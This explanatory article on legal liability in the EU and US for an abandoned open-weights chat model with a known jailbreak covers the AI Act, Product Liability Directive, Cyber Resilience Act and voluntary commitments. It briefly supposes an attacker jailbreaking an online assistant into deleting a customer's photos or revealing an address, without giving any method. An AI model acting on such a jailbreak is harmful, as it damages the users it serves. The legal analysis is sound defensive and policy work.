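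The base model's developer remains its provider. All providers must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. They must also keep technical documentation and give information to companies that build on the model, unless they have released the model under a free and open-source licence with public weights. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

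The Act's duties on dangerous behaviour apply only to models with systemic risk, which it presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models, open or not, must carry out adversarial tests, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. Training the invented base model took about a sixteenth of that computation, so these duties would not normally apply to its developer. None of them requires a developer to retest or repair other people's derivatives.

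### Compensation when an update is missing

The Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 law it replaces. The new Directive explicitly treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it online.

The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) explains that standalone online services are not products under that Act. A shop's chatbot that customers use only through a web browser would therefore usually fall outside the Act, but the Directive, which is broader in this respect, could still cover it.

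An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The damage can be physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or the loss or corruption of private data. Only individuals can claim, so if a chatbot destroys a business's files, the business would have to rely on its contract or on other laws.

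A manufacturer usually has a defence if the defect arose after it sold the product, but not if the defect is a missing security update that it could have supplied. The app company can send its customers a filter or new weights, so the disappearance of the chat model's uploader wouldn't excuse it. The Directive doesn't order anyone to issue updates, but a company that fails to issue one may have to pay for the resulting damage.

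Open-source software that people supply outside any business is exempt. If a company puts such software into a commercial product and a defect in the software injures someone, that person can claim from the company but not from the volunteer who supplied the software. The chat model's uploader therefore cannot face these claims, even if thousands of companies use the model.

Suppose an attacker uses the jailbreak to make an online assistant delete another customer's family photos. The customer could claim compensation from the company that runs the assistant, and the attacker's involvement would not reduce the company's liability. If the assistant instead revealed the customer's address, the Directive would not cover the loss of privacy alone, and the customer would probably turn to data protection law. A court could reduce or refuse compensation if the customer's own carelessness contributed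 to the harm.

It is unsettled whether a model that people can jailbreak counts as defective. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. All the models in Cisco's test could be jailbroken, so a court may find that people are not entitled to expect complete resistance. A claim that the model was defective would be stronger if the jailbreak had been public for months, a suitable filter was available and the company had done nothing.

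The status of weights is uncertain here as well. In its draft, the European Commission noted that the Directive excludes mere source code and other information such as e-books. Someone who sells only a weights file might argue that it is also information, but that argument would be much weaker for a finished app.

### Two users of the same abandoned model

The app company and a person who runs the chat model at home may have identical weights, but their legal positions are very different. The table shows what others owe each of them under the three laws if the jailbreak becomes known.

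| Party | Duty to the app company | Duty to the person at home |
|---|---|---|
| Uploader | None | None |
| Hub | No duty to repair the model or warn about it | The same |
| Base-model developer | A public summary of training data, plus technical information if the model isn't openly licensed | The public summary only |
| Maker of the loading software | Security fixes for its own program, if it supplies it commercially | The same |

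Neither user can demand a repaired model from anyone. The app company has chosen to sell a product containing the model, so it has to find a remedy itself. For an app sold from 2028, it owes its customers security updates during the support period, a warning if attackers exploit a vulnerability, and compensation if a defect injures them. Under the AI Act, it must also make sure people know they are talking to an AI system.

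The person at home is not a customer of anybody in the chain. They have no duties under these laws, because the AI Act's rules for people who use AI systems exclude personal, non-professional use. If the model harms them, they may have a negligence claim under national law, but they would have to find the uploader and prove fault. They would be better protected if they bought the company's app, even though it contains the same model.

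A commercial program for loading models gives the home user some protection, mostly against unsafe files. Its maker would have to fix a flaw that lets a malicious file run code. A model that the user chooses and downloads separately is probably not a component of the program, so the maker would not have to deal with a jailbreak in it. A model included in the program's installer is more likely to count as a component.

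### What open-source developers objected to

The Commission's first proposal for the Cyber Resilience Act, in September 2022, exempted open-source software outside commercial activity but defined "commercial activity" vaguely. In April 2023 the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, warned that it could become liable for products containing Python code even if it had earned nothing from them. It asked lawmakers to exempt public software repositories. The Eclipse Foundation and other open-source organisations complained in an open letter that the Commission had not consulted them enough and that the law could discourage open-source development.

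Debian's developers voted for a similar statement in December 2023. They argued that a project can't realistically separate commercial from non-commercial software, and that developers would stop sharing their work if they needed legal advice first. They also worried that reporting unfixed vulnerabilities quickly to the authorities would create a central collection that would attract attackers.

Lawmakers accepted much of this criticism. The final Act generally excludes open-source software that its publisher doesn't monetise, even if other companies build it into their products, and protects people who only contribute code to someone else's project. It also created a category of stewards, who have lighter obligations and can't be fined under the Act. The recital on hosting addressed the Python Software Foundation's request about repositories. Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline for manufacturers,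 but response teams may delay passing on sensitive reports.

Companies obtained further changes to the Commission's guidance before it was final. The Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, welcomed revisions that made routine security fixes less likely to trigger heavy compliance work. These revisions should help companies that patch an old model inside a product, if they know the rules. The Linux Foundation reports that more than half of small and medium-sized European firms are still unfamiliar with the Act.

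The exemptions protect volunteers from responsibilities they never accepted, and without them many people would probably stop publishing models. But they also leave no one legally responsible for an abandoned model until a business uses it. Article 25 of the Act offers one partial remedy by letting the Commission set up voluntary security attestations for open-source software. Users, companies or public authorities could pay for a check without waiting for the developer. If the attestations covered models, someone could have a popular abandoned one tested, but that would not repair it.

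### American law and voluntary promises

The United States has no federal law equivalent to the Cyber Resilience Act. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that makes deceptive claims about its product's security, and injured people can sue under state law, but courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. An American company that sells the assistant app in the EU has to follow EU rules there. Its American customers may receive the same security updates because maintaining two versions would cost more.

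California's law on advanced AI, signed in September 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The hypothetical base model took less than a hundredth of that to train, and the uploader's fine-tuning added almost nothing to that total.

Voluntary commitments have a similar limit. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google, promised the White House they would make it easier for outsiders to find and report vulnerabilities in their AI systems. In 2024 software companies began signing a pledge from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, to improve their products' security, partly by publishing disclosure policies and helping customers install patches. These promises concern the companies' own products, not models abandoned by uploaders who never signed them.
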